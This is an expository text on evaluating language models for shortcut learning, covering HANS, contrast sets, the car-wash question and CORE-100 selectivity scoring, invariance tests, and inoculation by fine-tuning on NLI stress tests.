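All four models labeled nearly every HANS example "entailment", so they were almost always right when the heuristics gave the correct answer and almost always wrong otherwise. An overall score would have hidden this pattern. BERT's six HANS figures average 55%, which looks like mostly guessing, but a guessing model would score about the same in both halves of the dataset.

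DA could not have avoided some of these failures because it ignores word order, and sentences like "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors" contain the same words. The other models could have done better. SPINN, which had the parse tree, did best on the subsequence items, where the hypothesis cuts across the units of the tree, but it got only 6% of the non-entailed ones right.

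BERT's accuracy varied by type of example. It scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object of the premise, but 39% on non-entailed conjunctions, such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" paired with "The actor saw the doctor". The 39% suggests some sensitivity to structure, but BERT was also less likely to predict entailment for conjunctions in general. It answered "entailment" for 77% of the valid conjunction pairs, its lowest score on any entailed type, and for 61% of the invalid ones, a difference of only 16 points.

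BERT showed better evidence of understanding on pairs whose correct label depends on a single connecting word. It accepted every hypothesis taken from a clause after a word like "because", which implies that the clause is true, and rejected about half of those taken from a clause after a word like "if" or "unless", which does not. It had learned only part of what "if" means, though. Given "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced", it could often tell that the doctor might not have resigned, but it scored 0% on items whose hypothesis was the other clause, such as "The lawyer danced".

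RoBERTa, the successor to BERT, did better on HANS without any special training. In *Looking at the Overlooked*, Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022) finetuned both models on MNLI, and each scored 98.5% on the entailed half of HANS. On the non-entailed half, RoBERTa averaged 48.2% over three training runs, while BERT averaged 29.3%, which was higher than in the original experiment.

### How people did

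A model could also fail on HANS because the sentences were too hard or the labels wrong, so McCoy and colleagues gave samples to crowdworkers and to three linguists unfamiliar with the project. The linguists agreed with the labels 97% of the time, so the labels are sound. The crowdworkers averaged 76%, well below the 92% that crowdworkers scored on MNLI in an earlier study.

So HANS is harder for people too, and a critic could say that the models merely found difficult sentences difficult. The crowdworkers' average can't answer this, but the split between the two labels can. They scored 75% on entailed pairs and 77% on non-entailed ones. Suppose that a reader guesses at random on a share $g$ of the items, follows an overlap heuristic on a share $h$, and reasons correctly on the rest. The heuristic is always right on entailed pairs and always wrong on the others, so the two accuracies are

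$$A_{E} = 1 - \frac{g}{2}, \qquad A_{N} = 1 - h - \frac{g}{2},$$

and therefore $h = A_E - A_N$. For the crowdworkers this difference is about zero, and guessing on roughly half of the items would account for all their errors. For BERT it is about 85 points. Guessing lowers both accuracies equally, so it can change the average a great deal without changing the difference.

The crowdworkers' average also depends on who remained in the sample. The researchers gave each of the 200 participants ten easy control items and excluded the 105 who missed any. This probably raised the average, but it would not have removed people who relied on word overlap. Five of the controls paired a sentence with itself, and the other five paired it with its negation, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" with "The doctor did not see the lawyer". Someone using the overlap heuristic would get both kinds right, because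 only the negation adds words that are not in the first sentence ("did", "not" and "see").

The balance between the labels is also an average, so people could still make the same mistake as the models on one type of sentence. One of the 15 non-entailed types in HANS uses garden-path sentences such as "Before the actors presented the doctors arrived", where readers tend to take "the doctors" as the object of "presented" until they reach the last word. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, showed people similar sentences, such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". People were right 95.4% of the time on simple questions ("Did the deer run into the woods?"), but only 37.0% of the time on questions that tested for the misreading ("Did the man hunt the deer?").

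If the HANS crowdworkers had scored 37% on this type and 80% on the other 14, they would still have averaged 77% on non-entailed pairs. They may well have scored above 37% on this type, because Amouyal and colleagues showed their participants the words one at a time, for less than half a second each. Those participants often gave the same wrong answer when the clauses came in the other order ("The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted"), and they made fewer mistakes when the noun was an unlikely object, as in "While the man hunted the child ran into the woods", so they weren't just reusing strings of words. Plausibility had a larger effect than word order. Every noun in the HANS vocabulary is a plausible object, which removes a cue that helps people avoid this error.

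### Whether the models use the heuristics

McCoy and colleagues concluded that the models' behaviour was consistent with the three heuristics. Saying that the models *use* these heuristics is a stronger claim, because something else could produce the same answers.

DA could not represent the sentences properly, which may explain its failure, but BERT probably could. Other tests had shown that BERT can match verbs with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects, and it learned to solve HANS when the researchers added similar pairs to its training data.

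A model trained on MNLI may also score poorly on HANS because the examples look so different from its training data. *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference* (2021) gives this as the likely reason for its own classifier's low scores. The sentences in its training pairs often had 20 or 30 words with only one or two in common, while HANS sentences are short and share nearly all their words. The classifier's unusual design made it especially sensitive to this difference, but the concern applies to other models too.

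The failure also occurs on human-written pairs, not just on HANS's templates. Rajaee and colleagues sorted the human-written pairs in SNLI by the share of hypothesis words that also appear in the premise. One pair with full overlap has the premise "The young lady is giving the old man a hug" and a hypothesis in which a young man gives the hug. On non-entailed pairs with full overlap, BERT scored 13.3% and RoBERTa 17.6%, while both scored 99.7% on entailed pairs with full overlap.

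The same experiment shows how narrow the rule is. BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs was 13.3% when all the hypothesis words appeared in the premise, but 83.0% when at least 80% of them did, but not all. If BERT had simply become more inclined to answer "entailment" as overlap increased, its accuracy would have declined gradually. The sharp difference fits the lexical overlap heuristic as McCoy and colleagues defined it, which no longer applies once the hypothesis contains a single new word. It doesn't show that BERT analyses sentence structure when one word is new, because in many such pairs the new word is enough to reveal the answer, as when "two men" becomes "two women".

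Rajaee and colleagues also found an opposite bias, towards predicting non-entailment when overlap is low. HANS cannot detect this bias because every hypothesis in HANS overlaps fully with its premise. When the two sentences shared fewer than a fifth of their words, BERT recognised only 55.5% of the entailed pairs but 96.7% of the non-entailed ones. The lexical overlap heuristic does not apply to such pairs, so the models must also have learned something broader about overlap.

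Nor do the three heuristics divide up the models neatly. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, compared BERT models that had the same MNLI training except for random choices such as the order of the examples. They took pairs of models with parameters $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ and measured the loss of the blends

$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

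The models fell into two clusters. Blending the parameters of models within a cluster kept loss low on ordinary MNLI data, while blending across clusters passed through a region of higher loss, which is evidence that the two clusters learned different strategies. Models in the smaller cluster behaved as though word order hardly mattered, and those in the larger one were more sensitive to syntax but tended to follow the constituent heuristic. But models in the smaller cluster tended to do better on the constituent items, which a strict lexical overlap rule would always get wrong, so the definitions of the heuristics only approximate what these models learned.

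Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, objected that HANS infers a general habit from an imbalance over many items, and does not show what the model relied on for any one of them. Their alternative was to ask which training examples had most affected each answer. The influence of training example $i$ is approximately

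$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\hat y} \cdot H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the loss on that example, $\mathcal{L}_{\hat y}$ is the loss on the test item with the model's own answer taken as correct, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A large positive value means that the model would have been less confident in its answer without that example.

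They applied this to a BERT model trained on 10,000 MNLI pairs, using 30 items from HANS. The training examples with the strongest influence, for or against the answer, tended to have high word overlap. This pattern was equally strong whether the model answered "entailment" or "non-entailment", so BERT was drawing on the same kind of training example even when it avoided the error. The pattern was about a fifth as strong on 50 ordinary MNLI items.

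Han and colleagues call this a necessary but not sufficient sign that the model exploits overlap. A model that had learned the intended rule might also rely on high-overlap training examples to classify a high-overlap item, because those examples are the most similar to it.

A more direct test is to change the overlap and check whether the model's answer changes, but the edit must preserve the meaning. If "The actor paid the doctor" follows from a premise, replacing "actor" with "teacher" lowers the overlap but also makes the hypothesis neutral, so a competent reader would change the answer too. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) points out that overlap is partly legitimate evidence. The heuristic goes wrong by treating it as sufficient for entailment.

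Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, used a language model to rewrite MNLI pairs so that the premise and hypothesis shared fewer words but kept the same relation. A program confirmed that the overlap was below a set threshold, and a second language model checked that the correct label had not changed. In an audit of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 had kept their label. For each of three measures of overlap, the rewriting lowered the predicted probability of *entailment* by 11 to 15 points on average. The effect held in all three training runs of both BERT and RoBERTa.

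This is good evidence that overlap affects the answer, though the measurement probably overestimates the size of the effect. Ravuru and Srivastava note that a rewrite cannot keep everything else the same and often removes several suspected cues at once. Even without correcting for this, the effect of 11 to 15 points is far smaller than the near-total failure on HANS. Most MNLI pairs contain other clues that a model can weigh against overlap, but HANS pairs offer little except sentence structure.

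## Testing whether an answer changes when it should

In half of the pairs in HANS, the premise entails the hypothesis, so a model cannot do well by always answering "not entailment". Many other challenge sets contain only cases where the suspected shortcut fails, and on these a model that always gives the cautious answer can score as well as one that understands the examples. Researchers can tell these models apart by changing the one fact that the answer should depend on and checking whether the model's answer changes with it.

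### Contrast sets

Minimal pairs come from linguistics, where the term means two words that differ in a single sound and have different meanings, such as "pat" and "bat". Such a pair shows that the language treats the two sounds as distinct. In research on language models, a minimal pair is two inputs that differ by one small edit that changes the correct answer. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, extended this from pairs to groups called contrast sets. Each contains an item from an existing test set and a few edited versions of it, most of which have a different correct answer.

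People who know the dataset well, ideally its creators, list the abilities it should test, draw items from its test set, and edit each item to test one of those abilities. In NLVR2, for example, a model must judge whether a sentence about two photographs is true. One true sentence described two similar chow dogs facing each other. The editors made it false by changing the dogs to cats, "two" to "three", or "similarly-colored" to "differently-colored". They also kept the sentence and replaced a photograph. These small edits change the label but leave most of the original's accidental clues in place, so a model that relies on those clues will give the old answer.

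The editors should not see a model's answers while they work, because the set would then target that model's weaknesses. For most datasets, each edit took one to three minutes, so 1,000 edits would take about 17 to 50 hours.

Gardner and colleagues measure *contrast consistency*, the share of contrast sets in which the model gets every item right, including the original. A model that gives the same answer to everything scores zero on any set that contains two different labels. They made contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a strong model on each. All ten scores fell, by 4.6 to 25.7 points. The table shows six of them, in percent. The measure of correctness varies with the task, so the rows are not comparable.

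| Dataset | Task | Original items | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Does a statement support a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two photographs? | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| DROP | Questions that need counting or arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
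| UD English | Which word does a phrase attach to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The edited items could be harder than the originals, so the researchers also answered items from four of the datasets themselves, excluding any they had written. They scored 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited items than on the originals. On film reviews, their score fell from 94.3% to 93.9%, while the model's fell by almost ten points.

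Some of the score drops suggest a particular shortcut. DROP's questions about which of two events came first usually mention the events in the same order as the paragraph. When the editors changed that order or the dates, the model scored 47.3, compared with 67.5 on edits that added a step of reasoning.

The UD English result shows why consistency is worth measuring alongside accuracy. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The percentages in the table mean that the parser was correct on 97 of the 150 original sentences and 69 of the 150 edited ones, but it got both sentences right in only 26 pairs and exactly one right in 114. Since there are usually only two plausible attachments, it must have chosen the same kind of attachment for both sentences in nearly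 all of those 114 pairs. Gardner and colleagues conclude that the parser mostly relied on the words before the phrase and ignored the words in it. The same parser had scored 95.7% on a standard parsing benchmark.

### The car-wash question

In February 2026, a Mastodon user asked four chat assistants whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash his car. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) recounts that Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all told him to walk. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

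The question spread quickly, and Wunderlich tested 53 models on it in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Eleven answered "drive" on the first try, and only five gave that answer in all ten further runs. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, 71.5% said "drive".

Two of the eleven models that were right at first, Perplexity's Sonar and Sonar Pro, oddly argued that walking 50 metres pollutes more than driving because walking burns calories and producing food takes energy. In the ten further runs, Sonar made the same argument each time but concluded "walk". Models may also answer correctly because they have already been exposed to the puzzle. Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist at IBM, says in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* that the puzzle no longer works on language models because it has "been learned" from the internet.

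Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Says Walk* that benchmarks made up entirely of such questions can't distinguish a model that accounts for where the car needs to be from one that answers "drive" to any walk-or-drive question because it treats that as the safe reply. Asking whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card separates them, because only the first model changes its answer to "walk".

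### Selectivity

Li and colleagues therefore write each scenario in two versions. In the *Active* version, an unstated constraint rules out the tempting answer. In the *Removed* version, one fact is changed so that the constraint no longer applies and the tempting answer is correct. In one pair, the object is a couch, which is too heavy to carry, in the *Active* version and a lamp in the *Removed* version.

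Let $p_A$ be the probability that a model chooses the action that the constraint calls for, such as driving, in the Active version, and $p_R$ the probability that it chooses the same action in the Removed version. *Selectivity* is the difference:

$$S = p_A - p_R.$$

A model that always responds to the constraint correctly has $S = 1$. A model that ignores it has $S = 0$, whether it always drives, always walks or flips a coin. The average of the model's accuracy on the two versions puts this on a familiar scale:

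$$\text{paired accuracy} = \frac{p_A + (1 - p_R)}{2} = \frac{1+S}{2}.$$

A model can make two kinds of error. *Over-activation* is acting on a constraint that does not apply, and its rate is $p_R$. *Under-activation* is missing a constraint that does apply, as in the original car-wash failure, and its rate is $1 - p_A$. A benchmark with only Active questions reports $p_A$. Subtracting the paired accuracy from it gives

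$$p_A - \frac{1+S}{2} = \frac{p_R - (1 - p_A)}{2}.$$

The ordinary score is therefore too high by half the difference (over-activation minus under-activation). It overstates the performance of any model that wrongly applies constraints more often than it misses them.

On CORE-100, a benchmark of 100 such pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the constraint's action in every Active trial ($p_A = 1.000$) and in 18.4% of Removed trials ($p_R = 0.184$). Its selectivity is $1.000 - 0.184 = 0.816$ and its paired accuracy is $1.816/2 = 0.908$, so its perfect ordinary score overstates its paired accuracy by $(0.184 - 0)/2 = 0.092$. GPT-5.4 had a $p_A$ of 0.916 and a $p_R$ of 0.306, which give a selectivity of 0.610, a paired accuracy of 0.805, and an overstatement of $(0.306 - 0.084)/2 = 0.111$.

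### From HOB to CORE-100

Li and colleagues had first built a broader benchmark, HOB (Heuristic Override Benchmark), with 500 prompts. Its scenarios combine a tempting cue, such as a short distance or a low price, with one of five kinds of constraint. Fourteen models averaged 84.2% on the 142 basic Active prompts. They did worst on *presence* constraints, which require an object to be at the destination, scoring 61.5% compared with 82% to 93% on the other four kinds.

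Accuracy fell to 73.9% on HOB's Removed prompts, which suggested that some of the correct answers on Active prompts came from a habit of caution. But the Active and Removed versions differed in too many other ways to be sure. One version of the gift-card prompt, for example, also mentioned a friend's birthday and left out a road trip. The average difference in length was about ten words, and only 4 of 100 audited pairs were close enough to count as minimal pairs.

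For CORE-100, the researchers wrote stricter pairs, whose versions differ in length by at most two words. Five raters from a pool of 22 trained annotators chose the better action in each version of 141 candidate scenarios, and no rater saw two versions of the same scenario in one round. A scenario qualified only if at least four of the five raters agreed on the action in every version, the raters were reasonably confident, and two auditors agreed that only the intended fact had changed. The researchers fixed these rules and the texts before testing any model on them, although they lowered the threshold for how natural a text had to sound because the original threshold would have excluded every scenario.

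Forty-one candidates failed. In one, the constraint was that post offices require an appointment for passports, which raters did not know. In another, the tempting choice was to use household bleach in a swimming pool, which can work. If scenarios like these had been kept, a model could have lost points for a reasonable answer.

### What paired scoring changed

Ten models answered each question seven times in July 2026, choosing between two labelled options. The table orders them by paired accuracy.

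| Model | Active accuracy (rank) | Over-activation | Selectivity | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 (2, tied) | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 (5) | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.921 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 (2, tied) | 0.17 | 0.826 | 0.913 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 (1) | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 (4) | 0.19 | 0.795 | 0.897 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 (6) | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.857 |
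| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 (8) | 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.826 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 (9) | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.819 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 (7) | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 (10) | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 0.933 |

Every model over-activated more often than it under-activated, so ordinary accuracy makes all ten look better than they are. Claude Opus 4.6 drops from first to fourth, DeepSeek R1 rises from fifth to second, and GPT-5.4 drops from seventh to ninth. The order at the top is uncertain because the confidence intervals of the first five models overlap. The human figure is probably too high, since the same ratings were also used to choose which scenarios to keep.

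The errors were consistent from one sample to the next. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the constraint's action in both versions of 19 scenarios and never chose the tempting action in both. Llama 4 Scout chose the constraint's action in both versions of 39 scenarios and the tempting action in both versions of 19, so both kinds of error contribute to its low selectivity.

Paired accuracy counts the two errors equally, but one may matter more to a user. Driving 50 metres for a gift card wastes a little fuel, while walking to the car wash leaves the car dirty, so a developer could reasonably prefer a model that errs towards driving. However, that model's success on Active questions would be poor evidence that its answers depended on the constraint.

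The models also still made the original error. Over-activation was about equally common for all five kinds of constraint, but under-activation was concentrated in presence constraints. On the Active questions, the models averaged 0.73 for presence constraints and at least 0.92 for each other kind. GPT-5.4 answered 47% of the Active presence questions correctly and 100% of the other Active questions. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, the models said "drive" 46% of the time on average.

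### How distance and the constraint combine

Selectivity compares two points, with the constraint and without it. For seven models with downloadable weights, Li and colleagues traced a whole curve by changing the distance. They read off the probabilities of the two answers directly, before the model could write out any reasoning, and computed

$$s = \log p(\text{walk}) - \log p(\text{drive}).$$

A positive score means walking is more likely than driving, and a score of 2.3 means it is about ten times as likely. They calculated the score at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, once for the car wash and once for a coffee shop, which is sensible to walk to if it is near.

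If the constraint decided the matter, the car-wash score would be negative at every distance, and changing the distance would make little difference. Instead, the curve fell with distance much as the coffee-shop curve did:

$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a negative number that does not depend on the distance $d$. For Qwen3-32B, the score at 10 metres was +8.4 for coffee and +4.9 for the car wash. The model switched to driving at 5 kilometres for coffee and at 2 kilometres for the car wash. The constraint made driving more likely, but at short distances the preference for walking outweighed it.

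GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven models to answer "drive" for a car wash 100 metres away. Its curve had the same slope, but its scores favoured walking so weakly (+0.9 even for coffee 10 metres away) that a modest shift kept the curve below zero throughout. Judged on the car-wash question alone, the model would seem to have understood the constraint. In Wunderlich's test, where models also had to give their reasoning, it answered "drive" in one run out of ten.

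The correlation between the two curves was at least 0.80 for every model, both for the car-wash question and for similar questions about a petrol station and a tyre shop. This is limited evidence for a constant shift, because any two curves that fall with distance will correlate. In several models the shift was clearly larger at short range. For Qwen3-8B it was −8.8 at 10 metres and −4.9 on average. In six of the seven models, the car-wash curve started above zero and later crossed it, which is better evidence because it could not happen if the constraint settled the answer.

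A model can also answer correctly across a whole range of questions while still weighing the constraint against a cue that should not count. When the researchers varied the price of a cheaper shop that could not do the job, the constraint shifted the scores of five of six models far enough that they chose correctly at every price, but their scores still moved with the price.

### Whether prompting fixes survive

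Adding an instruction to the prompt often seems to fix this kind of failure. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* looked for the layer of a prompt that corrects the car-wash answer. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The best model avoided the trap 54.8% of the time, and they report that prompting alone closes much of the gap. But every request contains a trap, so a prompt that makes a model find fault with sensible requests too would raise its score without penalty.

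Li and colleagues tested three instructions on both versions of the CORE-100 questions: to think step by step, to list the conditions that the goal requires, and to break the goal into steps or resources. Testing each instruction on four models gave 12 comparisons. After correction for multiple tests, selectivity improved in only one, by 0.041, when DeepSeek R1 was told to break down the goal. Six of the 12 estimates were negative. Telling GPT-5.4 to list the conditions left its Active accuracy almost unchanged (+0.004) but raised over-activation by 0.049.

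A fourth instruction was to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable. With this instruction, DeepSeek R1 acted on absent constraints far more often, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53. Its Active accuracy fell by only 0.003, so a test of Active accuracy alone would have missed this drop in selectivity.

With the instruction to list conditions, the share of all 500 HOB prompts that GPT-5.4 got right in all ten samples rose from 65.8% to 74.8%, and Llama 4 Scout's share rose from 51.2% to 57.8%. Llama's gain came entirely from the Removed prompts. On the Active prompts, which the instruction was supposed to help with, its score fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. GPT-5.4 improved on both kinds, so a shift towards caution does not explain its gain. HOB and CORE-100 also differ in format and scoring. Each instruction had only one wording, so other prompts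 might do better.

The grading method can create the same bias. Benchmarks often use a language model as the grader and give it a note on what each question tests. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade CORE-100 answers with a note describing the Active constraint, and it marked 95 of 96 correct Removed answers as wrong. When given only the question and the correct answer, it made no mistakes on the 480 answers they checked.

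### Whether an answer stays the same when it should

A model whose answers change after any edit, relevant or not, has not learned the task. CORE-100 includes a small check for this, using two extra versions of each Active question. One adds an irrelevant clause, such as the colour of the couch's cover, and the other states the constraint, for example that the couch is too heavy to carry. The irrelevant clause changed accuracy by at most 2.3 points, while stating the constraint raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 points.

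Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this property, called *invariance*, on a larger scale. Each of their problems describes a line of people by comparing neighbours ("Amy is in front of Bob") and asks whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. An equivalent version restates some of the comparisons from the other person's side ("Bob is behind Amy") and shuffles the list, which leaves the correct answer unchanged. The lines had from 4 to 1,024 people, with 200 pairs of problems at each length.

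Let $R$ be the share of pairs in which the model gets both versions right, $D$ the share in which it gets both wrong, and $U$ the share in which it gets exactly one right. Then

$$R + D + U = 1, \qquad \text{mean accuracy} = R + \tfrac{U}{2}, \qquad \text{agreement} = R + D.$$

With 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 had $R = 56.8\%$, $D = 10.5\%$ and $U = 32.7\%$. Its mean accuracy was 73.1%, but its answer depended on the wording in almost a third of the pairs. Average scores can hide this. Over all lengths, GPT-5-mini scored 70.0% on the original versions and 72.0% on the equivalent ones, even though 278 of its answers went from right to wrong and 314 from wrong to right.

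Agreement is not enough by itself, because a model can be wrong both times. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about moral judgement: a model that gave every case the same generic response would be perfectly invariant. Two unrelated answers can also agree by chance. If a model says "yes" with probability $q$ whatever the question, its answers to a pair agree with probability

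$$q^2 + (1-q)^2,$$

which is 74.5% for $q = 0.85$. One small model, Qwen3.5-9B, agreed with itself on 75.3% of pairs with eight people, but after a correction for its rate of "yes" answers, its agreement averaged no better than chance across all lengths. In another small model, Qwen3-8B, Jiang and Zhai disabled selected attention heads, components that move information between words. Agreement rose from 81.0% to 93.0%, while accuracy fell from 64.5% to 59.0% on the original versions and from 59.5% to 52.0% on the equivalent ones.

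For lines of up to 1,024 people, letting GPT-5.4 reason at high effort before answering raised its agreement from 79.2% to 99.4%, with nearly perfect accuracy. In a separate test with 2,048 people, the model at high effort scored 94.0% on the original versions but 65.0% on the equivalent ones. That test also distributed the reworded comparisons differently, so length alone may not explain the drop.

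Even a perfect score here would not show that a model had followed the chain of comparisons. The question is always about the two people at the ends of the line, and the person at the front is never behind anyone, so a model can find the answer from a single comparison that mentions either of them. This shortcut works equally well in both versions, so checking for agreement between them cannot detect it.

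Two other studies measured both properties in the same models. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) edited 50 programming problems and ran the models' code against the original tests. When they deleted 90% of the description but kept the function's name, models still passed about 85% of the time. When they instead swapped a decisive word, such as "max" for "min", a correct program should have failed the original tests, but only 54% of the programs did. That figure may overstate how often models adapted, because broken programs also failed the tests. Replacing the function's name with a neutral word made models more likely to adapt, which suggests that they had been using the name to recall a familiar solution.

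*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) applied both tests to seven language models that grade other models' text. It set the threshold for a changed verdict so that each judge kept its verdict on at least 90% of the irrelevant edits. On average, the judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of those edits, but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that altered what the text claimed, for example by strengthening a quantifier. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict on 56.1% of the edits that altered a claim.

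## What a failure on a challenge set proves

A low score on a challenge set has at least three possible explanations. The model's training data may lack examples of what the set tests. The model may be unable to represent the distinction, however much data it gets. Or the challenge set may be flawed, with wrong labels or with patterns unrelated to the skill it is meant to test. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and the score alone isn't enough to determine which explanation is correct.

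### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, try to separate these explanations by giving a model a small dose of the challenge set, as a vaccine gives a patient a little of a pathogen. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the model on the original dataset, then score it on the original test set and on the challenge set. The difference between the scores is the gap.
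2. Continue training the model on a small number of challenge items, at most 1,000.
3. Stop when accuracy on held-out original data has not improved for five passes.
4. Score the model again on both tests, using challenge items it has not seen.

The result can then point to an explanation.

| Original test | Challenge set | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy stays high | Accuracy rises to about the same level | The original training data lacked such examples |
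| No change | No change | The model cannot learn what the set tests |
| Accuracy falls | Accuracy may rise or not | The two datasets conflict, for example because one has giveaway patterns that the other lacks |

### The NLI stress tests

Liu and colleagues applied this mainly to a group of challenge sets from *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018). Naik and colleagues had sorted a leading MNLI model's errors by apparent cause. In their sample from the matched genres, 29% of the errors involved unusually high or low word overlap and 13% involved negation. They then wrote programs to generate new items for six of the causes. The last column gives the same model's accuracy in percent on the matched version of each test, except numerical reasoning, which has only one version. The model scored 74.2% on ordinary MNLI items.

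| Stress test | Premise | Hypothesis | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Then he ran. | He ran like an athlete and true is true. | 47.2 |
| Negation | Then he ran. | He ran like an athlete and false is not true. | 39.5 |
| Length mismatch | Then he ran and true is true (five times). | He ran like an athlete. | 48.2 |
| Spelling errors | Then he ran. | He ran like an athleet. | 51.1 |
| Numerical reasoning | Tim has 350 pounds of cement. | Tim has less than 750 pounds of cement. | 21.2 |
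| Antonymy | I love the Cinderella story. | I hate the Cinderella story. | 15.1 |

The first three tests add a phrase that is true whatever else is the case. For any hypothesis $h$,

$$h \wedge \text{true} \equiv h,$$

so the addition cannot change the correct label. The sentences are odd, but people can still judge them. In samples, human answers agreed with the labels on 91% of the word-overlap items and 85% of the length-mismatch items.

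Liu and colleagues inoculated ESIM and DA, two of the models that later failed HANS, against five of these tests. On word overlap and negation, ESIM needed only 100 examples, equal to less than 0.03% of the MNLI training set, to close more than 90% of the gap. Its accuracy on ordinary MNLI items stayed high. Liu and colleagues conclude that models fail these two tests mostly because the training data lacks similar examples.

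Spelling errors gave the opposite result. Neither model closed much of the gap, and neither lost accuracy on the original test. A version of ESIM that also took each word's letters as input did no better, so the problem was not only that misspelled words were missing from the vocabulary. Length mismatch showed the same pattern, but ESIM had little gap to close, since its score had been only 2.5 points lower than on ordinary items.

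On numerical reasoning, ESIM closed the gap with 100 examples and DA with 750, but both became substantially worse at the original task. Neither seemed likely to have learned arithmetic from so few sentences, so Liu and colleagues looked more closely at the test.

### When the challenge set is at fault

The program that wrote the numerical items made an entailed pair by changing a number in the premise and putting "more than" or "less than" before it in the hypothesis. To make a neutral pair, it swapped the two sentences of an entailed pair. For a contradiction, it either changed a number without adding a phrase or added a phrase without changing the number. The position of the phrase therefore gives away most of the labels. Three rules, applied in order, are enough:

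| Rule | Pairs it applies to | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| If neither sentence has "more than" or "less than", answer *contradiction* | 1,235 | 1,235 |
| If the premise has one of them, answer *neutral* | 2,664 | 2,532 |
| If only the hypothesis has one, answer *entailment* | 3,697 | 2,466 |

These rules correctly label 6,233 of the 7,596 pairs (82%) without comparing any numbers. (Liu and colleagues' appendix swaps the premise and hypothesis in the last two rules, but that would make the pair about Tim's cement neutral.) A model that learns such rules can pass the test by replacing the old shortcut with a new one.

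The antonymy test has a simpler flaw. Every item has the label *contradiction*, so a model can get a perfect score by always giving that answer. Liu and colleagues left the test out of their main analysis for this reason. Some of its labels are also doubtful, because swapping a word for its opposite does not always produce a contradiction. One of the original sentences was "They can change the tone of people's voice yes", and replacing "yes" with "no" hardly changes its meaning. When three annotators checked 100 items, at least two chose *contradiction* for 86% of them.

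The negation test has sound labels, but its name is misleading because a low score is poor evidence that a model misunderstands negation. Naik and colleagues expected the word "not" to push models towards *contradiction*, but compared with ordinary items, the models wrongly answered *neutral* more often, not *contradiction*. Wrong *neutral* answers also increased on the word-overlap test, where the added phrase has no negation. The likely cause is that the extra words make the hypothesis less similar to the premise.

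Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, built a better test of negation. They took sentences from SNLI and replaced one noun with a more general or more specific one. Holding flowers entails holding plants, but "not" reverses the direction, so not holding plants entails not holding flowers. BERT trained on SNLI scored 94.4% on items without "not" and 2.2% on items with it. Its predictions followed the relation between the nouns but did not reverse it under "not". Only 38 SNLI examples have a negation in both sentences. Adding MNLI, which has about 18,000 such examples, to the training data made almost no difference, perhaps because few of them depend on this reversal.

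The researchers then inoculated the models with negated items, using different nouns in the training and test items so that memorising noun pairs would not help.

| Model | Negated items before | Negated items after | SNLI before | SNLI after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2.2 | 90.0 | 90.8 | 90.5 |
| ESIM | 39.4 | 96.2 | 87.9 | 56.9 |

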